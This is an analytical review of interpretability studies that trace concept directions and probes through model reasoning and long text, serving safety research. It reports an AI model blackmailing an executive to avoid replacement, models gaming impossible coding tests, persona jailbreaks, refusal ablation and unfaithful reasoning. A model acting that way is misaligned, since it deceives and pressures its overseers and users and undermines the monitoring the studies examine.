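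This ambiguity affects the safety traces by Li and colleagues, because they selected their direction by its effect on refusal. A rise in the trace during reasoning could mean that the model represents the request as more harmful, that it is moving toward a refusal, or both. Plotting separate harmfulness and refusal traces would help, but Zhao and colleagues tested their directions on prompts, so researchers would need to check whether the directions still represent the same concepts during a long chain of thought.

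Even a dedicated refusal direction can have different effects in different models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested refusal directions in models that can use software tools. Low scores on these directions predicted unsafe tool calls in every model, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.86. Removing the direction reduced text refusals of harmful prompts in Command-R, Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. A refusal direction can therefore help predict unsafe tool calls even in models where removing it does not reduce text refusals.

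### From short prompts to long reasoning

A chat model that answers immediately must decide whether to refuse by the time it starts its reply. A reasoning model can also decide while writing its chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) therefore learned refusal directions by averaging activations over either the tokens at the end of the prompt or the whole chain of thought. Removing a refusal direction made all four of their reasoning models comply with more harmful requests, but less reliably than in earlier work on other chat models. It also typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%, so the directions weren't fully separate from the models' general abilities.

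In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered one reasoning model with a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt. The effect was much weaker when they kept the original reasoning fixed than when the model rewrote its reasoning under steering. A direction learned before the reasoning begins may miss influences that reach the answer through the written reasoning.

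Ordinary variation in context can also make a direction learned from tidy examples unreliable. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were typically 0.65 circle radii from that day's average, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. The preceding words could therefore move an activation almost as far as changing to a neighbouring day would.

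Most of this movement affected all seven days equally. The researchers replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions. This reduced the spread for each day from 0.65 to 0.23 radii. Subtracting one fixed midpoint, as the centred projection does, can't remove a shift that changes from passage to passage. On a trace, such a shift could look like a gradual change in the concept even if the concept's representation relative to its alternatives stayed the same.

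A label for the whole chain of thought may also be a poor guide to its individual steps. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested probes on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the larger model, a probe that predicted whether the final answer would be correct missed 81% of the cases where a single step had made the chain unrecoverable. No single probe they tested located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the chain. In the smaller model, even a probe trained to find that step did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs. Training a probe on long reasoning with the right labels therefore doesn't guarantee a useful trace.

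### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to learn separate directions for the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. This avoids scoring the reasoning with a direction from non-thinking mode, such as one Li and colleagues used. But each direction needs its own labelled examples, and the scores may be on different scales. If the researcher switches directions where the reasoning ends, the trace may jump there even if the concept hasn't changed. Plotting each direction across the whole text makes these false jumps easier to spot.

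For a concept that needs several dimensions, the researcher can use a subspace and plot two or more scores. This works well for days of the week, whose structure is known, and for harmfulness and refusal, which have separate labels. The scores still overlap if the directions aren't perpendicular. If the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, moving an activation 10 units along the harmfulness direction also raises its refusal score by 1. With a similarity of 0.8, the refusal score would rise by 8, and the second trace would add little.

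Curves need more data than lines because the researcher also has to label intermediate levels. Butt and colleagues fitted each curve to five levels of an attribute, using 800 sets of images. In their main test, lines left 62% of the movement between levels unexplained, compared with 47% for curves. A trace based on a curve would also have no simple direction to add or remove in a steering test.

Refitting the direction on generated text addresses the transfer problem more directly, but somebody has to label the reasoning steps, and training on long texts costs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that training on long contexts, of up to a million tokens, cost 22 times as much as training on short ones and gave a test error of 2.38%. A better probe design reached 2.53% using only short training texts. These probes are more complex than a single direction, but the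 result suggests that refitting isn't always worthwhile.

Refitting can also hide the change the researcher wants to study. If someone relearned the factuality direction after every turn of the chakras conversation, using the true answers about chakras as positive examples, each new direction would be fitted to score true answers above false ones. The trace could then stay high while the model's answers became completely wrong. Sorting chains of thought by whether the model eventually refused also causes a problem, because it produces an outcome probe instead of a direction for danger.

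Researchers can detect drift with less computation by keeping the original direction and testing it on reference questions at checkpoints throughout the text. At each checkpoint, they make a temporary copy of the conversation, add a question with each of its two possible answers, and compute the margin. With 50 questions and 20 checkpoints, this takes 2,000 short runs, although the model can reuse its cached computation for the earlier text. The questions appear only in the copies, so they don't affect the main trace. But asking a question may itself change how the model represents the topic, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge.

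More flexible methods can introduce errors of their own. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trained a neural network on the sequence of activations across a model's layers. The network could be accurate on familiar data, but its performance on other datasets was less stable. That performance fell substantially when the network was trained on one dataset whose questions usually came with a paragraph of context. The proposed explanation is that the network had learned features of the context and wording. The same risk applies to flexible methods that read activations across tokens.

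A single direction has fewer ways to fit such quirks, and the researcher can use it for both tracing and steering. One fixed direction is therefore a good starting point. The researcher can add reference questions to detect drift, and a second direction when there is a specific rival explanation, such as that the first direction tracks refusal rather than harmfulness.

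## Traces of emotion, character and subject matter in open-ended text

Many of the traces so far came from tasks with an outcome to predict, such as a refusal or a wrong answer, but a long conversation, a medical report or a coding session may have no single outcome. A trace can still show which concepts the model represents at each point in these texts, though a high score can mean two different things.

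Suppose a model is summarising a novel about a desperate kidnapper and its desperation score rises. The concept is described, because it belongs to what the model is writing about. Now suppose the same score rises while the model is failing a programming task, and the model then cheats. The concept may be operative, meaning that it influences what the model does next. The height of the curve doesn't distinguish the two cases. (The line blurs in fiction, where a character's desperation also shapes the next sentence.)

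### How Anthropic learned its emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied both kinds of case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and learned a vector for each:

1. Claude wrote paragraph-long stories in which a character experiences the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.
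2. The researchers ran the model on each story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over all 1,200 stories for that emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They removed the parts of the vector that lay along the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text.

This is a difference of means with the other emotions as the negative examples. Anything the stories share, such as their narrative style, cancels out. Finally, the researchers found the principal components that explained half the variance in neutral transcripts and projected them out of every vector. This step made the scores fluctuate less from token to token, but the main findings held without it.

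The researchers then checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents, where the strongest activations fell on passages that illustrated the right emotion. They also wrote prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone who has lost their savings and received an eviction notice. In the most convincing check, they varied the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking and kept the surrounding words nearly the same. As the dose increased, the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell, a change that vocabulary can't explain.

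### Whose emotion the score follows

Vectors learned from stories might register only the emotions of people in the text. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, such as a message from a user who was nervous about AI. Scores at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, correlated at 0.87 with scores during the first 20 tokens of the reply. For scores at the end of the user's message, the correlation was 0.59. Eight prompts are few, but the result suggests that the model's activations shifted toward the emotion of the reply before the model wrote any of it.

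The vectors appear to follow whichever emotion matters most for the current or upcoming text, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something else. A classifier chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

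The model could still represent a lasting emotional state in a nonlinear form, or it could use attention to retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens when needed. An emotion trace that falls to its usual level therefore doesn't prove that the emotion has stopped affecting the output.

The model also represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along nearly perpendicular directions. These directions aren't tied to the user or the Assistant, since nearly the same directions appeared in dialogues between characters with ordinary names. A researcher reading a trace therefore has to keep track of whose turn it is.

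### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The inbox reveals that the company is about to restrict Alex's access and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The test uses an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone in this scenario.

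In one transcript, the "desperate" score stayed low during routine emails and rose sharply when the model read Kyle's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. The score was high again as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to threaten Kyle, then dropped when the model answered a friendly email from the chief executive. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, interprets the early rise as Kyle's desperation and the later one as Claude's, in its role as Alex. Both scores come from the same vector, so telling the two characters apart depends on what the model was reading or writing at the time.

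The researchers tested whether the vector affected behaviour by steering with it. They used a related scenario in which the company plans to replace Alex with another AI system, and pushes equal to 5% of the typical length of an activation:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Toward desperate | 72% |
| Away from desperate | 0% |
| Toward calm | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% |

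(Anthropic's shorter account gives the 22% as the rate across a suite of scenarios, while the full paper gives it for this one.)

Steering toward other emotions provides a partial control. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the increase doesn't come from negative emotion in general or from any steering of that strength. Anger raised the rate at low strength but lowered it at high strength, when the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. A low blackmail rate can therefore occur alongside behaviour that is just as bad.

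The second test used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to sum a list of 100,000 numbers about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The lists in the tests were regular sequences, so the model could pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula, but that program would give wrong totals for some other lists.

In a transcript where the model took this shortcut, the "desperate" score was low during the first attempt, rose as attempts failed and was highest when the model considered the shortcut. It fell once the tests passed, then rose again briefly while the model double-checked. Across the seven tasks, the cheating rate was about 5% with strong steering away from desperation and about 70% with strong steering toward it. For "calm", the rate was about 65% with strong steering away and about 10% with strong steering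 toward it.

Steering away from calm produced outbursts in capital letters, but steering toward desperation could increase cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed. Someone reading only the text would have missed that influence, but the researchers had added it themselves. In the unsteered transcript, the desperation score rose at phrases about failed tests and strict time limits, which a reader could also see.

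To find striking examples, Sofroniew and colleagues also ranked more than 6,000 evaluation transcripts by their score on each vector and read the top fifty. In one coding session, the "desperate" score rose when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens. Examples chosen this way show what high scores can look like, but not how often running low on tokens produces one.

### Claims about feelings and an informal replication

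Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions". They claim that representations of emotion concepts cause the model to behave somewhat as a person with that emotion might. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they note that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those in human brains. Anthropic argues in a shorter account that reasoning about models as if they had emotions can be useful for predicting their behaviour, but leaves open whether models experience anything.

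Anthropic also proposes using spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning. In the blackmail transcript, however, an alarm on the "desperate" score could have gone off when the model was only reading Kyle's email.

The project page *Gemotions* describes an informal replication on a compressed version of Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B. It used the same 171 emotions and 171,000 stories, but Gemini wrote the stories instead of the model under study. As in Claude, the main dimension separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions. The second dimension separated hostile from tranquil emotions, whereas in Claude it resembled emotional intensity.

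The steering results were much weaker. Gemma blackmailed in 86% of unsteered trials, 89% when steered toward desperation, 82% toward calm and 91% away from calm. The differences all went in the expected direction, and the page presents them as proof of causal influence. But with 100 trials per condition, a gap at least as large as the 9 points between the two calm conditions would appear about 6% of the time even if steering had no effect. The high unsteered rate also left little room for an increase.

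The *Gemotions* scores on ordinary text suggest that a concept's curve can be high even when the text doesn't express that concept. Of the 171 vectors, "desperate" had the third-highest average score on both a general text collection and a set of chatbot conversations. Most chatbot conversations aren't desperate, so the high average probably reflects an offset in that vector's scores.

### Drift away from the Assistant character

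While each persona vector measures one trait, *The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model has moved from its default Assistant character. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as ghost, lawyer and jester. The axis is the average activation for the default character minus the average across the roles the model fully adopted. A high score means the model is close to its default character.

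They then traced conversations of up to 15 turns with users simulated by other AI models, averaging the activations over each of the model's turns. The scores stayed in the Assistant range during coding and writing help but fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

The model's "drift" appears to be more a reaction to the user's latest message than a movement that accumulates over turns. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous turn. The analysis pooled four kinds of conversation, so part of the first figure reflects differences between them, such as between coding and therapy messages. A trace may therefore fall steadily because the user's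 messages become steadily more personal.

The score can also return to the Assistant range quickly. In one conversation, Qwen was prompted to play a broker who trades on inside information, and the score started far from that range. Ordinary how-to questions brought it back. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated attempts, after consistently complying with earlier unethical requests.

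To test whether the score was related to behaviour, the researchers created 2,750 opening turns in different roles and followed each with harmful requests. The further the first turn was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the second, with correlation magnitudes of 0.39 to 0.52. The axis measures only distance from the default character, so it doesn't identify the character that has replaced it. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

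They also developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the score falls too low:

h′ = h − v̂ · min(h · v̂ − τ, 0)

Here τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 5, capping adds 2 along the axis to an activation that scores 3 and leaves one that scores 7 unchanged. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same measures, so the true reduction may be a little smaller.

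In one conversation, Llama's score fell slowly as a simulated user in distress grew attached to it. Llama eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, the model recognised the signs of distress and suggested seeking other people's company. The replay reused the user's original messages, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded to the capped model.

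### Disease concepts in clinical text

Subject matter is easier to define than character, especially where experts have already labelled it. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used hospital discharge notes that professional coders had labelled with diagnosis codes. They grouped the codes into 17 broad disease chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, and learned a direction for each chapter in 11 Qwen and Gemma models. They computed each direction as a difference of means on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents each activation using a few active features from a large dictionary.

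They scored each generated token by its target-chapter dominance:

dominance = p(c*) − (1/17) Σ p(c)

Here p(c) is the projection onto the direction for chapter c, and c* is the note's true chapter. If the true chapter scores 12 and the average over all 17 chapters is 9, the dominance is 3. If general medical language raises every score by 5, the dominance is still 3. The measure therefore removes shifts that affect all chapters equally, which can distort a trace along a single direction.

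For each model, the researchers traced 170 generations of up to 2,000 tokens, ten for each chapter. Base models continued the discharge note, while chat models wrote a clinical assessment of it. Average dominance was positive throughout. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect size stayed near 0.5 from the 100th token to the 2,000th. If this means the average was half a standard deviation above zero, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, dominance would still be negative in about 31% of generations at any given token. The researchers chose each model's most responsive layer, which tends to inflate the effect.

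Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the models continue to represent a disease while writing about it, which is useful for monitoring. They describe the concept as a persistent state of the generation, but their result doesn't show that the representation sustains itself. The note stayed in the context, so attention could retrieve the diagnosis at every token. The models were also writing about the same patient, and the new text kept mentioning related symptoms and treatments.

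A researcher could vary this experiment by keeping the note in the context and asking for something unrelated, such as directions to the hospital car park. If dominance stayed high, the model would be representing the disease even when its own text wasn't about it. The researcher could also remove the note partway through a clinical assessment to see how much the trace depends on access to the original.

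Steering suggests that these directions slightly influence the diagnosis. Adding the true chapter's direction throughout generation produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes in the three models tested. Adding random directions didn't improve accuracy, and adding the wrong chapter's direction reduced it.

A separate multiple-choice test also found positive effects, but the published prompt pairs 11 of the 17 chapters with the wrong code ranges. For example, it lists circulatory diseases as 460–519, the range for respiratory diseases. If the experiment used this prompt, the correct answer was ambiguous for many notes.

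The dominance score might also indicate which of two answers is better. Qwen3.5-27B answered orthopaedic questions with no assigned role, as a matching specialist and as a specialist in another field. A surgeon in training and a medical student then compared the answers without knowing which was which. The researchers had predicted that the raters would prefer the answer with higher musculoskeletal dominance. They did so in 56% of the 194 judgments that weren't ties, which is not clearly better than chance, and in 76% of the 50 judgments with the largest differences in dominance.

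The second figure is promising, but the 50 judgments came from at most 38 cases, and both raters judged the same pairs. The raters also complained that answers from the mismatched specialist brought in irrelevant blood disorders. Those digressions would lower both the musculoskeletal score and the quality of the answer, and they are visible in the text, so a count of orthopaedic terms might have predicted the preferences just as well.

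### Separating a described concept from an operative one

One way to separate description from influence is to keep the content fixed and change what the model is inclined to do with it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* did this by changing the model's persona. The researchers trained linear outcome probes on activations from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. One of the personas was evil, and its preferences tended to be the opposite of the Assistant's. For a task such as helping with fraud, two explanations of the probe then make different predictions:

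| What the probe follows | Score as the Assistant | Score as the evil persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How harmful the task is | Low | Low |
| How much the model prefers the task | Low | High |

A probe trained on the Assistant's choices also predicted the evil persona's choices. Steering along the same direction changed the choices of both, though this evidence covers only Gemma. Different personas therefore seem to share much of one preference representation.

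In a related test of emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to rank the activities by Elo score. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank higher (r = 0.71), and steering with that vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average. The "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74, and steering with it lowered scores by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with preference predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85). Detection and steering results often disagree, so their agreement here is stronger evidence than either result alone.

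In the blackmail test, steering the model away from desperation reduced the blackmail rate to 0%, which is the best evidence that the unsteered model's blackmail depended on desperation. But subtracting a fixed amount of the desperation direction can push the desperation score below its normal range, which might disrupt the behaviour for other reasons.

Capping the "desperate" score would avoid this by changing only unusually high activations. Applying the cap only while the model reads Kyle's email in one test, and only while it writes its own reasoning in another, would show which of the two rises in the trace contributed to the blackmail.

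## How early in the reasoning the outcome can be read

If a probe can predict a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may not affect the answer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such early signals in unaltered reasoning, and most found some. But an early prediction doesn't show that the answer was already fixed, because the reasoning that follows could still change it.

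### Before the first word of reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". They recorded the activation at the final colon, when the model had processed the question but written nothing. Their outcome probe is the direction given by the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no".

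They learned a direction from 500 questions for each model and task, and tested it on 500 others. They also took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning, either with an ellipsis or with a slightly edited version that implied the wrong answer. These are the ranges across the five models:

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
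| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answers Gemma 2 2B would later give almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. The model was right only 77% of the time, so the probe can't simply have been tracking the true answers. The activation at the colon evidently held information about the model's own judgement, including its mistakes.

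When Cox and colleagues mapped the directions to vocabulary words, the top words included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social questions. They suggest that the probe recovers a general concept, such as implausibility, which then determines the answer. If so, the same vector is both an outcome probe and a concept direction.

*Therefore I am. I Think* applies a similar test to actions. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, received requests and descriptions of software tools, and had to decide whether to call one. Sometimes no tool fitted the request or the user had left out necessary details. The researchers trained separate logistic-regression probes at nine positions, from the last prompt token to the first token after the reasoning, to predict whether the model would call a tool.

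At the last prompt token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. AUROC dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at its end more than 80% of the time.

The study attributes the dip to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. A more mundane explanation is that the activations at a token in the middle of a sentence mostly encode what the model needs to predict the next word. The model could still retrieve its tentative choice from earlier tokens through attention, and a probe on one token would miss it.

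### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give evidence for the more mundane explanation. They trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would eventually choose, mainly in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The training questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test that relies largely on recall. In DeepSeek-R1, the best probe on a single token's activation was right only 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

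An attention probe did far better, with 87.98%. It learns how much weight to give each token so far, takes the weighted average of their activations and classifies the result. The answer was therefore readable from certain tokens but not from most of them, and a single-token trace would have missed it for much of the reasoning. (Both percentages are averages over all positions in the text, so 87.98% isn't the accuracy before the reasoning starts.)

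An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that the successful probe reads the model's answer rather than computing it. The control supports this less strongly than they suggest. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a probe trained on them would score near chance even if the same probe, trained on real labels, could learn to compute part of the answer.

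They compared the attention probe with two other ways of finding the answer partway through the reasoning:

- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and infers which option the model is leaning toward, or replies that it can't tell.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model's eventual answer is available internally but the text doesn't yet reveal it. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, adds that the term isn't meant to imply deception.

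The contrast between easy and hard questions was measured by the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, the easier benchmark, and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast was less clear.

The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions, which tell it not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A model that starts by restating the question and listing the options will therefore look performative at that point, even if it is about to do useful work.

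Model size gave a similar pattern. On MMLU-Redux, the average accuracy of the best attention probe was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. A small model may have to work through the options on questions that a large one can answer from memory, so a question's difficulty depends on the model.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux answers show how much individual curves can differ. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% throughout. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in option B, which follows Python 2 syntax. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions,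 and both the text and the probe switched to option C, so stopping at 90% confidence would have recorded the wrong decision.

Reconsiderations, realisations and reversals were rarer in responses where the probe's confidence stayed high. In 215 of 522 responses, its confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. Those responses contained 0.020 of these moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Within a response, however, the moments didn't reliably come before or after a jump in the probe's output. The pattern varied with the model, the dataset and the number of steps the researchers allowed between the two events.

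Early stopping measures how much the later reasoning contributes. When Boppana and colleagues accepted the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. According to Goodfire, the same threshold saved 33% of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. Most of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, which has the easier questions, therefore added little accuracy on average. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, although an average can hide cases like the Python question. Boppana and colleagues report no steering test.

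### Signals that fade, return or reverse

In other studies, the trace changes so much during the reasoning that its early value would be a poor guide to the rest.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted option, they labelled its reasoning motivated. They used a keyword filter to remove responses that mentioned the hint, then trained recursive feature machines on the models' activations.

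Before the reasoning began, the probes predicted motivated responses with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of telling motivated responses from those in which the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full reasoning text. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

An AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 is well short of perfect prediction, so the reasoning could still affect the outcome. The early probe may also detect something other than a commitment to the hinted answer, such as uncertainty. A model that is unsure about a question is probably easier to sway, so a probe that measured only uncertainty could predict motivated reasoning even if the model hadn't yet chosen an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't test the signal by steering.

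They also trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell to nearly 0.25 (chance) in the middle and rose to 0.95 by the end. They interpret the rise as the model returning to the hint when it is about to answer. But the hint remained in the prompt throughout, so the drop doesn't show that the model had stopped using it. The high accuracy at the end doesn't show that the model followed the hint either, since accuracy was also high when the final answer went against it.

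A refusal trace can mislead in the opposite way, by staying high until just before the model complies. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) traced a refusal score through the reasoning of models that often comply with harmful requests, including versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The score rose gradually, levelled off and then dropped sharply at the formatting tokens that close the reasoning. In better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, it dropped little or not at all.

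Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses, but their probe can't establish this. They trained it on 256 examples, contrasting refusals of harmful requests with ordinary replies to harmless ones, so it mixes harmfulness with refusal, two concepts that Zhao and colleagues separated in prompts. If the plateau mostly reflects harmfulness, the models recognised the harm all along and may never have intended to refuse.

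The drop seems to affect behaviour. Yin and colleagues traced it to a small set of attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful responses to below 10%. When they instead cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often, which suggests that the reasoning helped produce the compliance. A forecast from the middle of the curve would have assigned high confidence to the wrong outcome.

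In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of unfaithfulness. They ran Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning texts that earlier benchmarks had labelled faithful or unfaithful. To make layers comparable, they converted each activation into scores for how strongly it disposes the model to produce each word. They took the difference between the average scores for faithful and unfaithful texts as a direction. They then traced two curves along this direction, one from the activations and one from the words in each part of the text.

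On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the internal and visible curves moved more similarly when the reasoning was faithful, especially near the end. On algebra problems, a related measure in the later layers showed no difference between faithful and unfaithful reasoning for the first 30% of the text. After that, the faithful curve levelled off, while the unfaithful one kept falling and dropped sharply at the end. Detectors built on these patterns had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.74 across five datasets, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

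These curves come from one model reading text that was mostly written by other models. They may therefore separate late because a reader can recognise unfaithful reasoning only near its end, for instance when the conclusion doesn't match the steps. The curves don't show when the model that wrote the text went wrong. There was also no steering test.

Some experimental models reason in continuous vectors without producing text. Such a model feeds an activation back in as its next input, instead of choosing a token, and repeats this several times before answering. A researcher can still train an outcome probe at each step, or stop the process early and ask for an answer. But a monitor or text-only baseline has no text to read, so it is harder to tell what an early signal adds. The later vectors might confirm the early answer, revise it or have no effect on it.

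### Steering the early signal

Cox and colleagues tested whether the early signal influences the outcome by pushing activations along their answer direction while the model wrote. They used questions the model had originally answered correctly, and with enough steering, more than half of the answers flipped.

On a yes-or-no task, this figure needs a control, because a model that guesses at random will flip half its answers. Pushes along random perpendicular directions of the same length often flipped close to 50%. The answer direction always had a larger effect than the random ones, most clearly in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where random pushes did less damage. Strong pushes also left many responses without a readable answer.

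The reasoning in flipped responses sometimes supported the new answer and sometimes contradicted it. When asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered Qwen model equated it with whistleblowing and answered that it was. Another model's reasoning correctly identified limes as the cheapest fruit on a stand, but its answer rejected the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues argue that the first kind of response shows that the model can still reason, and that the second shows that the answer can change without support from the written reasoning.

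However, GPT-5-mini judged that 108 of a random sample of 200 flipped responses had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general damage. Only 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, and 40 had true premises with the wrong conclusion. Because the researchers kept steering until the end, the steering could also have changed the limes answer as the model wrote it. The example shows that an answer can bypass the reasoning under steering, but it doesn't show that the model had fixed the answer at the colon.

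*Therefore I am. I Think* reports steering on 100 held-out requests in each direction, with the vector taken from the last prompt token. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the highest strength:

| Model, benchmark and mode | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, with reasoning | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
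| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, with reasoning | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, with reasoning | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, with reasoning | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision, with a similar activation norm, flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to tool calling.

The steered reasoning usually supported the new decision. Asked to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool could set the volume, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Steering switched Qwen to calling a tool in 62 When2Call cases. Two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of them, and in 53 of those the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions.

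The study describes this as rationalisation after the fact, but the model could produce the same text by inventing a reason and then acting on it. In one case where steering suppressed a call, Qwen wrote at length that "Pleasanton" might need a state name, then asked the user for one. This was a poor reason, but it may still have changed the decision.

The rows with reasoning switched off support the same conclusion. Flip rates were higher with reasoning than without it in all four comparisons, and about twice as high in three of them. If the vector acted on a decision made before the reasoning, one might expect similar rates in both modes. Part of the vector's influence therefore probably came through the reasoning, either because the reasoning's content changed or because a longer response gave the vector more tokens to act on.

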